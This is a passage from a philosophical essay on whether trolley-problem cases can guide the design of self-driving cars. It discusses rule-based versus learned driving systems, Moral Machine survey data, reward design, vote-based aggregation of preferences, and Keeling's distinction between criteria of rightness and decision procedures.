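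However, watching a car's behaviour is not enough to know how to correct it. For that task, Evans and colleagues propose that experts decide in advance which features of a situation matter morally, such as a pedestrian being a child, and that the car apply decision rules to the competing claims of the people at risk. Although they reject the idea of a reasoning machine, thinking about unavoidable crashes still leads them to a largely top-down design. This supports Himmelreich's milder claim about what such cases suggest, even though the coffee machine example counts against the strict one.

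### Two cars that crash alike

Imagine two cars that behave identically in every trolley case, although one follows written rules and the other has learned to drive from examples. In the tunnel case, both hit the wall, and their responses still match if someone adds a second passenger or turns the pedestrian into a child. Suppose also that everyone agrees these responses are right. Trolley cases then give a city no reason to license one car rather than the other, though the city might have other reasons to prefer one.

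Rule-based cars and cars that learn from data differ in how their makers can explain a fatal crash. Suppose the victim's daughter asks why the car hit her father. The maker of a rule-based car can show her the rule it applied, and she can argue that the rule is unjust. The maker of a learned car can show her thousands of simulations in which the car does the same thing. The simulations are evidence that the crash was not a fluke, but they don't give her a reason for the car's action that she could dispute.

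A new law then forbids cars from mounting the pavement in a crash. The first maker adds a rule, while the second has to either retrain its network or add a written check, which would make its design a mixed one. The two cars behaved the same way before the law changed, but they may not afterwards.

**Accountability.** Somebody wrote and approved the rule in the first car, whereas different people chose the recordings, set the rewards and approved the tests for the second, and perhaps none of them considered a crash like this one. The difference matters less for the company as a whole, because it released the car in either case and can accept responsibility for a crash and promise to update the software. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls that Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its experimental cars caused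 a collision with a bus in 2016, and promised to update the software to predict buses better.

The maker of the rule-based car could easily add a dial that lets passengers choose how much weight their own safety gets. Jason Millar similarly thinks owners should select their car's accident algorithm. Nyholm and Smids reply that society would first have to agree to give owners that right, and that a mixture of algorithms on the road would make cars harder to coordinate and less safe. The learned car could have a dial too, but its developers would have to train it with the dial's position as an input and test its behaviour at every setting. It is harder to avoid deciding whether passengers should have a dial when one is easy to provide.

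None of these differences is inevitable. One company might refuse to disclose its car's rules, and another might document its car's training so well that investigators learn a great deal from it. Still, a city choosing between two real cars may reasonably care which one is easier to explain or correct.

The cars might also behave differently outside trolley cases. They do the same thing when a pedestrian's death is certain, but one might brake for a 2% risk that the other ignores. Even if they behaved identically in every situation, only one maker would give the daughter a reason.

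The illustration supports Himmelreich's conclusion, but for a different reason. It puts a learned car through trolley cases, so it cannot rely on the premise that such cases belong to top-down design. Trolley cases fail to settle the choice of framework because a verdict about who should be harmed does not determine how the car should come to act on it. This would be true even if trolley cases suited both frameworks equally well.

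### Whether the argument proves too much

This version of the argument also applies beyond trolley cases. Two cars could behave identically at every crosswalk and still differ in how easily people can explain or revise what they do, so no verdict about a car's behavior settles how to build it. If that is a fault in trolley cases, it is also a fault in the ordinary traffic situations that Himmelreich wants ethicists to study instead.

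Himmelreich's best answer is that the comparison is a matter of degree. In ordinary traffic, a car that follows written rules and a car trained on human drivers are unlikely to behave the same way. He doubts that written rules can specify how much to slow, and he warns that a car trained on human drivers may copy their prejudices about whom to yield to. Someone who thinks hard about a crosswalk will soon notice a difference between the frameworks, but someone who thinks about the tunnel may not, because that case stipulates what the car knows and what will happen, which removes much of the perception and prediction in which the cars would differ.

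This makes the crosswalk a better prompt, but trolley cases can still be used to compare frameworks. An examiner can use one test route to compare two driving schools, even though the route contains no question about teaching methods. Similarly, a tester could give both cars a thousand variations on the tunnel and count how often each did what its makers intended. If the tester used only strict trolley cases, the comparison would cover only the last step, selecting one of several known outcomes.

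Nyholm defends a more general version of this point. He thinks that comparing car crashes with trolley cases is almost bound to be useful, at least indirectly, because listing the differences helps to clarify what matters in real crashes. He and Smids, for example, drew attention to the planning stage by asking how a programmer's position differs from a bystander's. Himmelreich concedes something similar in a note, saying that trolley cases still serve as a teaching device here. Keeling goes further and argues that we can use them to identify the values that any car should reflect.

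### How the options shape the answer

The Moral Machine offers some evidence about what the format of a trolley case can hide. Its players had to kill one group or the other. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this made people look more willing to discriminate than they are. They divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to choose how to program cars, such as whether to kill men to save women or the reverse. The other could also choose to treat the lives of both equally.

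When forced to choose, 87.7% would save women over men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. The wording may have increased support for equal treatment, because that option was the only one that did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans, in which the equal-treatment option was for the car to decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering the characteristic being tested. Most people still chose it, with 84.7% doing so for social status.

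The table combines figures from the article with figures from its supplementary tables. The supplementary figures are as reported by Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*.

| Group to save | Chose this when forced | Chose equal treatment, first study | Chose to ignore the difference, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 87.7% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
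| Children over elderly people | 96.1% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More people over fewer | 99.6% | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The last row needs a correction to the original because the second study's supplementary table swaps the entries for saving more and fewer people. Bigman confirmed the mistake to Paulo and colleagues. With the entries corrected, 81.6% wanted to save more people, and 17.9% wanted the car to ignore the numbers. The extra option therefore changed people's views about numbers much less than their views about gender or age.

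In a reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team pointed out that "treat equally" could just as accurately be worded "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds far worse. They also said that players who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, the results would have shown no preference for the young.

The team also had evidence from an optional page, where 585,531 players adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Players still strongly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. Social status was the one clear exception. Players had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but mostly moved that slider to the middle.

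However, each slider started at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that players may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. They also point out that "equally" is ambiguous. If it means choosing at random, a car would kill the larger group about half the time, which almost nobody wants.

More precise options changed the answers again. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 102 people dilemmas about age, gender and status. Instead of "equally", the third option was one of three impartial rules, which were not to intervene, to choose at random, or to alternate between the two kinds of victim. People chose not intervening 76% of the time when it was offered, choosing at random 67% and alternating 61%. In the dilemmas about age, only 41% of answers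 were impartial, and the rest favoured the young. The sample was small, and the changed wording makes it hard to compare these figures with the earlier ones.

These studies support Himmelreich only by analogy. A player who must click on the man or the woman cannot express the view that gender should not matter, or that it matters more whether anyone can explain the car's behaviour. The researchers did not test views of the second kind, because even the options they added were instructions for a car to follow. In their third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans to choose between whole cars, and 89.9% preferred one that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considered age, gender and status. Both cars decided by stated criteria, and participants could not choose one that had learned to drive from examples.

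The studies also show that the limitation comes partly from survey design. Adding an option revealed a view that the forced choice had hidden, and researchers could add questions about design frameworks in the same way. Bigman and Gray come close to raising such a question when they say that a car can treat people equally by not detecting their gender or age. Designers have to decide what a car should detect in either framework. Excluding gender or age may be harder in a learned car that works from raw images, because a network without a label for gender could still respond to clothing or height.

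### Whether ethics and engineering have drifted apart

The worry about drift combines an engineering premise with a prediction about ethicists. The engineering premise is stronger now than when Himmelreich wrote, because leading developers have moved much of the planning into learned models. But mixed designs such as Waymo's retain some written limits, so engineers could still implement an explicit principle, such as an ethicist's conclusion that a car should never mount the pavement.

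There is evidence that ethicists often leave out technical implementation. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book on dilemmas involving self-driving cars in which two invented professors debate philosophy, law and public opinion. Hölzer thinks an engineer should join them to ask how anyone could put their principles into a working system. Hölzer cites a 2023 literature review by Poszler and others, which found that most publications applying ethical theories to cars' decisions did not mention technical implementation.

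This fits the prediction but does not confirm Himmelreich's explanation. Philosophers who say nothing about implementation may have given no thought to the car's design, rather than assuming it was top-down. They could neglect engineering just as easily when writing about crosswalks.

### The separate doubt about control

Himmelreich's doubt about whether trolley cases can happen is a different objection. It concerns whether a car can still affect who gets hurt once a crash has become unavoidable, while the design objection concerns how the car arrives at its response. A car with a learned driving policy might respond quickly and precisely without applying any principle, and a rule-based car might have a good principle but be unable to act on it because its brakes have failed.

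Besides raising the problem of speed, he argues that failures in a car may be linked. A fault serious enough to make a crash unavoidable may also leave the car unable to steer. He claims only that trolley cases might be impossible given how cars work and how traffic behaves, not that they are contradictory.

In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Rebecca Davnall (2019) uses findings about how vehicles move to argue that the best response in all such cases is an emergency stop, so the car never faces the dilemma. Nyholm explains her view as applying to a car in working order, for which braking hard is always safer than swerving. Nyholm and Smids, however, think that a car can retain significant control even in an unavoidable collision, because it can calculate the likely results of different combinations of braking and swerving. Their runaway truck is a harder case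 for Davnall than the tunnel, because the truck may keep coming after the car has stopped.

Evidence about tyres, brakes and reaction times could settle much of the dispute about control without affecting the objection that trolley cases assume one design framework. If engineers found a way for cars to keep full control in every unavoidable crash, the doubt about control would disappear, but a city would still have to decide whether to license a car whose maker can show the rule it followed or one whose maker can show only how it usually behaves.

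## Ethical choices in training a car that learns to drive

A learned car's response in the tunnel, like its response to everything else, follows from how its developers train it. They do not write down what it should do there. Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, think this is the real reason to doubt that trolley cases can guide engineers.

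### Two programmers and one training set

Basl and Behrends describe a debate between optimists and pessimists. Optimists want to reach a verdict about a trolley case and then program cars to act the same way in the matching crash, which pessimists think is a mistake. Basl and Behrends side with the pessimists but reject most of their reasons. One complaint is that trolley cases are unrealistic. Basl and Behrends answer that people turned to the cases because some crashes closely resemble them, so a critic has to identify a difference that matters. Nyholm and Smids had argued that trolley cases differ from real crashes because they ignore legal and moral liability and treat outcomes as certain. Basl and Behrends reply that a thought experiment can include both liability and uncertainty. For example, it can specify the legal consequences for the person who throws the switch, or give the switch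 an 80% chance of diverting the trolley.

This reply saves thought experiments in general, though a case with an unreliable switch no longer meets Himmelreich's definition of a trolley case.

Their own reason for pessimism is how machine learning works. Developers who want a car to swerve away from a crowd might add scenes with crowds to the training data and mark swerving as the desired output. But the same network also controls how the car merges, parks and waits at crossings, and training it on the new scenes may change how it does those things.

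Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers on one team who disagree about how much of the training data should show unavoidable crashes. The first wants none, because the car will very rarely face such a crash and should train for situations it is likely to encounter. The second replies that doing the right thing in these crashes is extremely important, even if they are rare. The first answers that including many crash scenes could make the car less safe in typical driving, and could even lead it into unavoidable crashes more often. Both programmers are making ethical claims about what the dataset should contain.

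Some invented figures for one year make the disagreement concrete.

| | Trained without crash data | Trained with crash data |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in ordinary driving | 100 | 120 |
| Unavoidable crashes | 10 | 12 |
| Deaths in each unavoidable crash | 3 | 1 |
| Deaths in all unavoidable crashes | 30 | 12 |
| Total deaths | 130 | 132 |

In a dilemma, the car trained with crash data kills one person where the other car kills three, but it drives slightly worse the rest of the time. If both programmers want to save as many lives as possible, they should choose the other car, because the crash-trained car's worse driving outside dilemmas kills more people than its handling of dilemmas saves.

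The answer depends on the figures. Crash data prevents 18 deaths in unavoidable crashes, so it is worth using if it causes fewer than 18 extra deaths in ordinary driving. If ordinary deaths with crash data were 117 instead of 120, the total would be 129 and the same principle would favour the car trained with crash data. At 118, the two cars would tie.

Suppose the programmers came to accept the principle by thinking about the original trolley case, in which turning the trolley saves five people but kills one. An optimist would conclude that a car should never drive into a larger group to spare a smaller one. Yet the principle can recommend a training set that produces a car that occasionally drives into the larger group. Basl and Behrends say that programmers who accept this result have taken the lesson of the trolley case into account "in just the right way". Basl and Behrends do not endorse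 the principle or either way of training.

The example assumes that training on crash data conflicts with learning ordinary driving, but Basl and Behrends offer no measurements of such a conflict. A large network might learn both skills without getting worse at either, or crash scenes might teach it to recognise danger earlier and so improve its everyday driving. In that case the second programmer would easily win the argument. But the team would have to find this out by training and testing cars, and could not learn it from a verdict about the tunnel.

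There is also a gap between Basl and Behrends's premise and their conclusion. In 2020 they were confident that machine learning would be central to the systems that detect objects, but their argument applies fully only if the planner has learned its behaviour too. Learned planners like Waymo's now fill much of that gap. In a later chapter, *Trolleys and Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Behrends and Basl argue that writers on trolley cases had relied on a mistaken assumption about how engineers were likely to build AVs, and they extend the lesson to any technology that uses machine learning. Himmelreich makes a similar complaint about the cases themselves, whereas Basl and Behrends object to a particular use of them, turning a verdict about one crash directly into an instruction for one crash.

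### Driving as a sequence of decisions

A car makes many decisions a second, each affecting what it can do next, whereas a person at a trolley switch decides only once. Roff (2018) starts from this difference in *The folly of trolleys*. She expected AVs to rely on a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of how to act over time without full knowledge of one's surroundings.

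The pedestrian between the parked vans can illustrate its parts. A state is the actual situation at one moment, including whether she is about to step out. The car cannot see the state directly, so it relies on observations, such as a camera image of her head turning, which may be incomplete or misleading. Its actions might be braking, easing off or holding its speed. After each action it receives a reward, a number that is high for good results and negative for bad ones. A policy specifies which action to take given what the car currently believes, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over time. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything relevant to predicting the next state.

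The belief is a set of probabilities that sums up what the car has observed so far. Suppose the car starts with a 10% probability that the woman will step out, then detects her turning towards the road. Of people who are about to step out, 60% turn this way, as do 20% of everyone else. Out of 100 pedestrians with the same starting probability, 6 would turn and step out, and 18 would turn and stay where they are. The probability that she will step out is now 6 in 24, or 25%. Easing off delays the passenger by a second at most and gives the car time to observe her again, which may raise or lower the probability. In the tunnel case, observing again would gain nothing, because what will happen is already stipulated.

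Basl and Behrends have a fair answer to Roff's point about uncertainty, since a thought experiment can include probabilities. Her point about sequence is harder to answer, because if the car could have slowed three seconds earlier, the most important choice came before the trolley case began.

Designers' values enter through the reward. If developers penalise a collision by 1,000 points, each second of delay by 1 point, and nothing else, the car may learn to drive fast towards people at a crossing and brake at the last moment, because frightening them carries no penalty. The developers could subtract 5 points for each person who jumps back. The car would then accept up to 5 seconds of delay to avoid startling one pedestrian, and somebody has to decide whether 5 is the right number. Roff cites a POMDP system that Cunningham and colleagues built in 2015 to decide when to overtake and merge.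 It considered both how quickly the car would reach its destination and how comfortable the passengers would be. When such aims conflict, she argues, the engineer's method of trading them off is a choice about values as well as mathematics.

Even a setting that looks purely technical can matter morally. POMDPs usually discount future rewards, so a later harm counts for less than an immediate one. At a discount of 10% per second, a collision ten seconds away counts for about 35% of its full penalty. A car with that setting would be too willing to enter a junction it might not be able to clear.

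Roff also argues that training on trolley cases would be futile. A learning system learns by making mistakes and might need hundreds or thousands of versions of a case. She mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who let a drone crash more than 11,500 times so that it could learn to navigate. Simulation has weakened this practical objection, because developers can simulate as many collisions as training requires. Her more fundamental objection is that developers have to specify the right answer before the system can learn it, and philosophers have not agreed on one. This objection applies equally to startling pedestrians, because nobody has proved that 5 is the right penalty for that.

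She is too quick to say that trolley cases pose no real problem for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and can simply save the five. Both programmers want to save the most lives, but they still have to work out which training set would do that.

Roff predicted in 2018 that AVs would most likely use POMDPs, but her main argument does not depend on that prediction. A car that imitates human drivers may have no reward, but it still acts repeatedly on incomplete information, and its developers still decide whose driving it should copy. Roff also worries about effects beyond the car itself, for instance that shops will send AVs to affluent customers while people in areas without fresh food remain unable to afford the service.

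### Learning from answers to dilemmas

Researchers have also built systems that learn from people's answers to trolley cases. These systems are the best counterexamples to the claim that trolley cases need top-down design, because nobody has to state a moral principle for the system to follow.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 players of the Moral Machine. Their method has four steps:

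1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Use the choices to estimate how that voter would judge any outcome.
3. Combine all the individual models into one.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the combined model to choose among the available outcomes.

The second step describes each outcome by 23 features, including how many people of each type would die and whether they were crossing legally. It then gives each voter a weight for every feature. Suppose one voter's weights are −1.5 for the death of a girl, −1 for a man and −0.2 for a dog. An outcome that kills the girl scores −1.5, and one that kills the man and the dog scores −1.2. The model uses the standard bell curve to convert the difference of 0.3 into a probability, and predicts this voter would choose the second outcome about 62% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the voter's actual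 choices most probable.

The third step averages the weights of all 1.3 million voters, because a car would have no time to consult them individually in an emergency. In the last step, the car scores each outcome with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their model's assumptions, this outcome wins or ties for first place under a wide range of common voting rules, so designers do not have to decide which of those rules is fairest.

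To test the averaging, Noothigattu and colleagues compared its choices with a simulated vote among the individual models in 3,000 dilemmas. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how well averaging reproduces a vote among the models, which may be inaccurate. In a separate test with artificial voters, 30 choices per voter yielded the right winner 84.3% of the time, but the real players had made only about 14 each. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and the absence of any information about probabilities or degrees of harm. They also ask whether gender and profession should count at all.

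Averaging also lets voters gain by exaggerating. Suppose two voters have a weight of +1 on some feature and a third has −1, so the average is positive. If the third voter answers as if the weight were −3, the average turns negative and that voter wins. The other two can exaggerate as well. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses this contest between a larger and a smaller group. In any stable outcome, where neither group can gain by changing its answers, the majority gets its way in every case. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tries to address such fairness concerns by training one model per country on the same data and having the countries vote over 100 successive decisions.

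The voting system is at most a partial counterexample, because it is bottom-up only in the ethical sense. On the road, it would add up weighted features as a cost-function planner does, and an investigator could read the 23 weights.

The Ethical Decision Head is bottom-up in both senses. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, designed it as a neural network that would take control from a car's ordinary driving software when braking cannot prevent a collision, and choose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios, each described by 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians are in each direction, and set aside 40 of the scenarios for testing. Two students with no training in ethics were shown pairs of responses and chose the one they considered more ethical. A second network learned to predict their preferences,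 and its predictions supplied most of the reward for training the first.

In 42.5% of the test scenarios, the trained network chose the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians, which the researchers called the utilitarian answer. When they trained the network directly on a reward they had designed instead of the students' feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the students had rewarded self-sacrifice, and that the network had faithfully learned ethics as people practise it.

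The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Swerving left was the utilitarian answer in half of the 200 scenarios, but the network trained on the students' feedback never chose it. The network often swerved right, so a general reluctance to swerve cannot explain this. Self-sacrifice does not easily explain the low score either, because the utilitarian answer counts only pedestrians, and a car that sacrificed its occupants to spare pedestrians should score well. Mbrice and colleagues describe the model of the students' preferences as overfitting to noise, which suggests a training failure more than a moral outlook. The two accuracy figures also may not be comparable, because 90.3% is not a possible score on a single test of 40 scenarios, where 36 correct answers make 90% and 37 make 92.5%. The researchers also acknowledge that, with two raters, nobody can tell a common human tendency from a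 personal quirk.

The experiment still works as a counterexample. A network learned to respond to trolley cases, well or badly, without applying a written principle.

Language models are a third example, although the tests cover their text answers and not how they would steer. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model versions on Moral Machine scenarios. Most judged 10,000 scenarios each, while those that reason at length before answering judged 5,000 each. For each model, Takemoto calculated how strongly each of the nine Moral Machine factors affected its choices and measured the distance between those nine numbers and the human averages.

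Larger models were closer to the human pattern, by about 21% on average for each tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable values inside a network. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for roughly half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length also came closer, especially small ones. Takemoto cautions that nobody has tested whether a smaller distance means better judgment in practice. The human averages also come from forced choices. Bigman and Gray found that most people would rather treat men and women equally when they have that option, so a model that matched the averages would reproduce some preferences that many of the players might reject.

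### A moment of choice and a list of options

Each of these systems needs someone or something to set up the dilemma, even though none needs a designer to supply a moral principle. The voting system applies only when all technical ways of avoiding the dilemma have failed and the law has not settled the matter, and it then receives a finite set of outcomes to score. The Ethical Decision Head chooses among three actions, and language models answering Moral Machine scenarios choose between two. The countries voting over 100 decisions also receive a fixed list each time. Mind Matters (2020) quotes the Moral Machine's researchers as conceding that "AVs will have many options beyond staying or swerving". They kept the scenarios simple because realistic ones would make it hard to separate the effects of different factors.

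Mbrice and colleagues also removed the sequence of decisions that Roff emphasised. Each of their scenarios ends after one decision. They blocked the network from braking, so it could not learn the emergency stop that Davnall recommends.

A separate module for dilemmas would spare the ordinary driving network from training on crash data, but the two programmers would still have to weigh ordinary driving against rare dilemmas when deciding how readily the module should take over. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fleet brakes hard a million times a year and that only ten of these events are unavoidable crashes. If the software that predicts whether braking will be enough makes one mistake in 10,000, the module will take over about 100 times when braking would have worked, and only about ten times when it would not. Each mistaken takeover could turn a near miss into a collision. Developers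 could make the module less ready to take over, but it would then miss some of the crashes they built it for.

These particular systems use a fixed list of options, but a car could learn from dilemmas without one. Developers could place a simulated car in thousands of situations like the tunnel, let it steer and brake continuously, and subtract points for each person it injures. The car would not need a module to detect dilemmas or a menu of responses. The verdicts from trolley cases would affect only the size of the penalties. This design would avoid both assumptions, but developers would again have to decide how much of the training to devote to such scenes.

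### Dilemmas as a test of ethics

Researchers also use dilemmas to grade systems after training. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset together with a measure of performance on it. A benchmark for recognising images, for example, might count how often a program gives a photograph the correct label. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that grading a system's ethics this way is a category mistake, because a moral dilemma is designed to have no right answer. Philosophers vary the situation in a dilemma until people's intuitions change, then look for an explanation. Foot's two duties, for instance, explain why someone might approve of steering the tram but condemn the judge.

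In *A Category Mistake* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, LaCroix describes how researchers set out to learn what is ethically correct but end up measuring what most people prefer, or more exactly, what most survey respondents said they preferred. Even if a car always acted in line with those answers, this would not show whether it acts rightly.

LaCroix considers the reply that there are no objective moral facts, in which case public opinion may be the best standard available. He accepts that survey data would then be the right tool for measuring what people find acceptable, but he objects that researchers often present the result as a measure of ethics.

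The charge applies more to some of this work than to the rest. Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system can make "credible" decisions, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that they never equate credible decisions with ethical ones. Takemoto states that the human averages are not a universal moral standard, but also says that models closer to them have more reliable moral judgment. In saying this, Takemoto slides from agreement with people to moral reliability, as LaCroix warns against doing.

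LaCroix's claim that dilemmas have no right answer is too strong. Thomson thought it plainly wrong to push the man off the footbridge, and her puzzle depends on that verdict being correct. LaCroix also calls survey answers and moral facts "orthogonal" because they have no necessary connection, but they could still tend to go together. He needs only the weaker claim that agreement with a survey does not establish that a decision is right.

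The Moral Machine team had a different reason for consulting the public. As Nyholm recounts, they argued that even a solution all ethicists accepted would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use AVs, which might eventually save many lives. The philosopher John Harris replied that society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation rather than gut reactions to cartoons. Both can be right, because a survey can help a government predict resistance to a rule even if the results give no reason to think the rule unjust.

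LaCroix does accept some uses of dilemmas in AI. Researchers may use survey answers as a proxy if the answers represent the thing they stand in for and the researchers are clear about what they are measuring. He also says that dilemmas could validate a system if philosophers had established the correct moral theory. The Ethical Decision Head allows a limited form of this validation, since its score measures agreement with a stipulated rule about pedestrians. An engineer can use the score to check whether a network follows the rule, but not whether the rule is good.

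Dennis, Quan and Slavkovik, who surveyed benchmarks for machine ethics, report that the field has no agreed standards for comparing systems. LaCroix worries about the consequences if trolley cases become the standard, particularly because companies do most AI research. The two cars in the table show why he might be right. A benchmark of unavoidable crashes would score the car trained with crash data higher, because it kills one person in each such crash instead of three. A company that wanted to advertise the more ethical car would then have a reason to sell this one, even though it kills 132 people a year and the other kills 130.

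## The reply that trolley cases test principles and do not program cars

Keeling thinks trolley cases should not be used to settle what a car should do in a crash, as researchers who turn them into benchmarks or crash modules expect them to do. He answers four objections to trolley cases, including Himmelreich's objection about design, which he calls the Impossible Deliberation Argument. In Keeling's version, answers based on trolley cases presuppose a top-down car that follows explicit rules. AVs usually rely on learned algorithms that contain no such rules, so they cannot deliberate in the way those answers require.

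Himmelreich claimed mainly that trolley cases fit top-down design best. Keeling answers an argument for a stronger claim and accepts part of it, calling the argument "a decisive objection" to collision optimisation algorithms, which take a trolley case as input and return the actions the car may perform.

### Leben's rule

Keeling's example of such an algorithm is from the philosopher Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). Leben wanted an alternative to simply saving the most lives, and drew on John Rawls, who asked what principles people would agree to if they did not know what position they would occupy in society. Rawls thought they would choose to make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as maximin. In Leben's version, the car estimates each person's chance of survival under each available action, then picks the action that makes the lowest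 chance as high as possible.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog's summary of the proposal, gives an example in which four pedestrians stumble into the road and the car can either slow down and hit them or swerve into a wall. The last row of the table adds the expected number of deaths.

| | If the car slows | If the car swerves |
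|---|---|---|
| Passenger's chance of survival | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Each pedestrian's chance of survival | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Lowest chance | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Expected deaths | 3.81 | 1.03 |

Leben's rule selects slowing, because 0.05 is higher than 0.01, although this will probably kill almost four people instead of one. If two actions tie, the program compares their next-worst figures, and it chooses at random if all the figures tie. Leben answers the objection that slowing is counterintuitive here by saying that any moral rule leads to some counterintuitive results if a car follows it consistently. He adds that the result looks less strange to someone who really does not know which of the five people they will be.

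The rule also protects whoever is most fragile, so a person could gain by taking fewer precautions. According to the blog, this incentive is weak because such crashes are rare and precautions help at all other times.

Keeling first objects that the rule requires knowledge a car will not have. The car may not know how many people are involved, let alone their chances of survival. In the example, if the software put each pedestrian's chance of survival at 0.009 instead of 0.05, the car would swerve and probably kill its passenger. No real system could estimate survival that precisely in the second before a crash.

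Keeling also objects that Leben's rule needs top-down design, but this concedes too much. Developers could train a network in simulation and set its reward after each run equal to the lowest chance of survival that its action gave anyone. The network would learn to behave roughly as Leben recommends without containing his rule. The simulator would supply the exact number of people in the scene, although the finished car would still have to rely on its sensors.

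### What makes an act right and how to decide

In his main reply, Keeling distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which is an account of what makes an act right whether or not anyone reasons by it, from a decision procedure, which is a method an agent follows in deciding what to do. The distinction comes from debates about utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if it does the most good overall.

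Suppose a utilitarian has a friend in hospital. She could estimate how much happiness each possible use of her afternoon would produce, and visit only if visiting would produce the most. But the estimate would take time and might well be wrong, and her friend would not be pleased to learn of it. She may do more good by visiting out of gratitude for past kindnesses. According to her theory, the visit is right because of the good it does, even though she never calculated that good. Utilitarianism is her criterion of rightness, and gratitude is part of her decision procedure.

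Similarly, a car controlled by a trained model can do what the right moral principle requires without any representation of harm or duty. It may brake for a pedestrian because of the parameters set in training. Keeling thinks philosophers should look for principles of this kind, which explain what matters in a collision, whether that is utility, fairness, rights, responsibility or some combination. They do not need to write instructions for the car. The Impossible Deliberation Argument then fails, because the car does not have to deliberate to satisfy such a principle.

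### An ideal gas and a skidding motorcyclist

Keeling compares trolley cases with the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law is fairly accurate for many real gases. Similarly, a trolley case might show how one feature of an act affects whether it is permissible, even if no car ever faces that case.

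The comparison with the ideal gas law supports Keeling's point that a case can be unrealistic and still useful. But physicists can measure a real gas to find where the law breaks down, for example at very high pressure, while nobody can measure the permissibility of a real crash. Keeling responds by putting the burden of proof on the critic. If a feature matters in the ideal case, people should assume that it matters on the road unless they have good reason to think the two are radically different.

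Keeling's main example is a motorcyclist skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If the AV brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into him, it will kill him but deflect the skid, and the pedestrians will be unharmed. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the AV to brake. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, it would have to ram the motorcyclist. So something else matters too, and he suggests it is the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

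Keeling uses this case against Julian de Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote that the main safety goal of any driver is to avoid harm. He takes them to mean that nothing else affects whether an act is permissible. Their sentence does not imply this, since a main goal can have limits. The case is still a good argument against anyone who holds the stronger view, including an engineer who proposes minimising total casualties as the only rule.

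The case is weaker evidence for Keeling's explanation because ramming the motorcyclist differs from braking in several ways. Ramming kills him instead of letting others die, uses his body to stop the skid, and presumably endangers the AV's own passengers. Any of these differences might explain why braking seems permissible, and philosophers would need further cases to separate them.

### From a principle to a car

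Keeling proposes value-sensitive design as a way to apply moral principles to the design of cars. In this process, engineers, philosophers and other stakeholders work out the ethical implications of technical decisions as they make them. He describes the process only briefly, but his own case shows what a team might discuss.

Suppose developers train a network in simulation and subtract 1,000 points for every death in the scene. When the motorcyclist skids towards four pedestrians, the network loses 4,000 points if it brakes and 1,000 if it rams him, so it learns to ram him. If the developers subtract points only for deaths that the car causes, the network loses nothing by braking and learns to brake. But this second penalty doesn't train the car to help anyone, even by sounding its horn.

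A compromise would subtract 100 points for each death that the car merely allows. Braking would then lose 400 points, and ramming would still lose 1,000. This resembles Foot's view that the duty to help is weaker than the duty not to injure. With more than ten pedestrians, however, the car would ram the motorcyclist, so the team would have to decide whether saving any number of people could justify that. An engineer who had never thought about killing and letting die might choose one of these penalties without noticing that the choice was a moral one.

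Keeling's own example of a principle for the process is harder to use. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the Principle of Permissible Harm to explain people's judgments across a wide range of trolley cases. Keeling quotes Shelly Kagan's summary of its basic idea, which is that killing one person may be justified if the event that kills him also saves a greater number, but not if that event is only a means to saving them. When a bystander turns the trolley, the turn both saves the five and kills the one. In the footbridge case, the heavy man's death is the means of stopping the trolley, so the principle forbids pushing him.

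A network outputs a path, but the path does not show which effects are means to others. Recordings of human drivers would not help, because drivers almost never save people by hitting someone else. An engineer would need a substitute for the idea of a means that a simulator can calculate. The engineer could rerun each fatal collision with its physical effects removed, so that the vehicle passes through the victim. If the others still survive, the collision was not the means of saving them.

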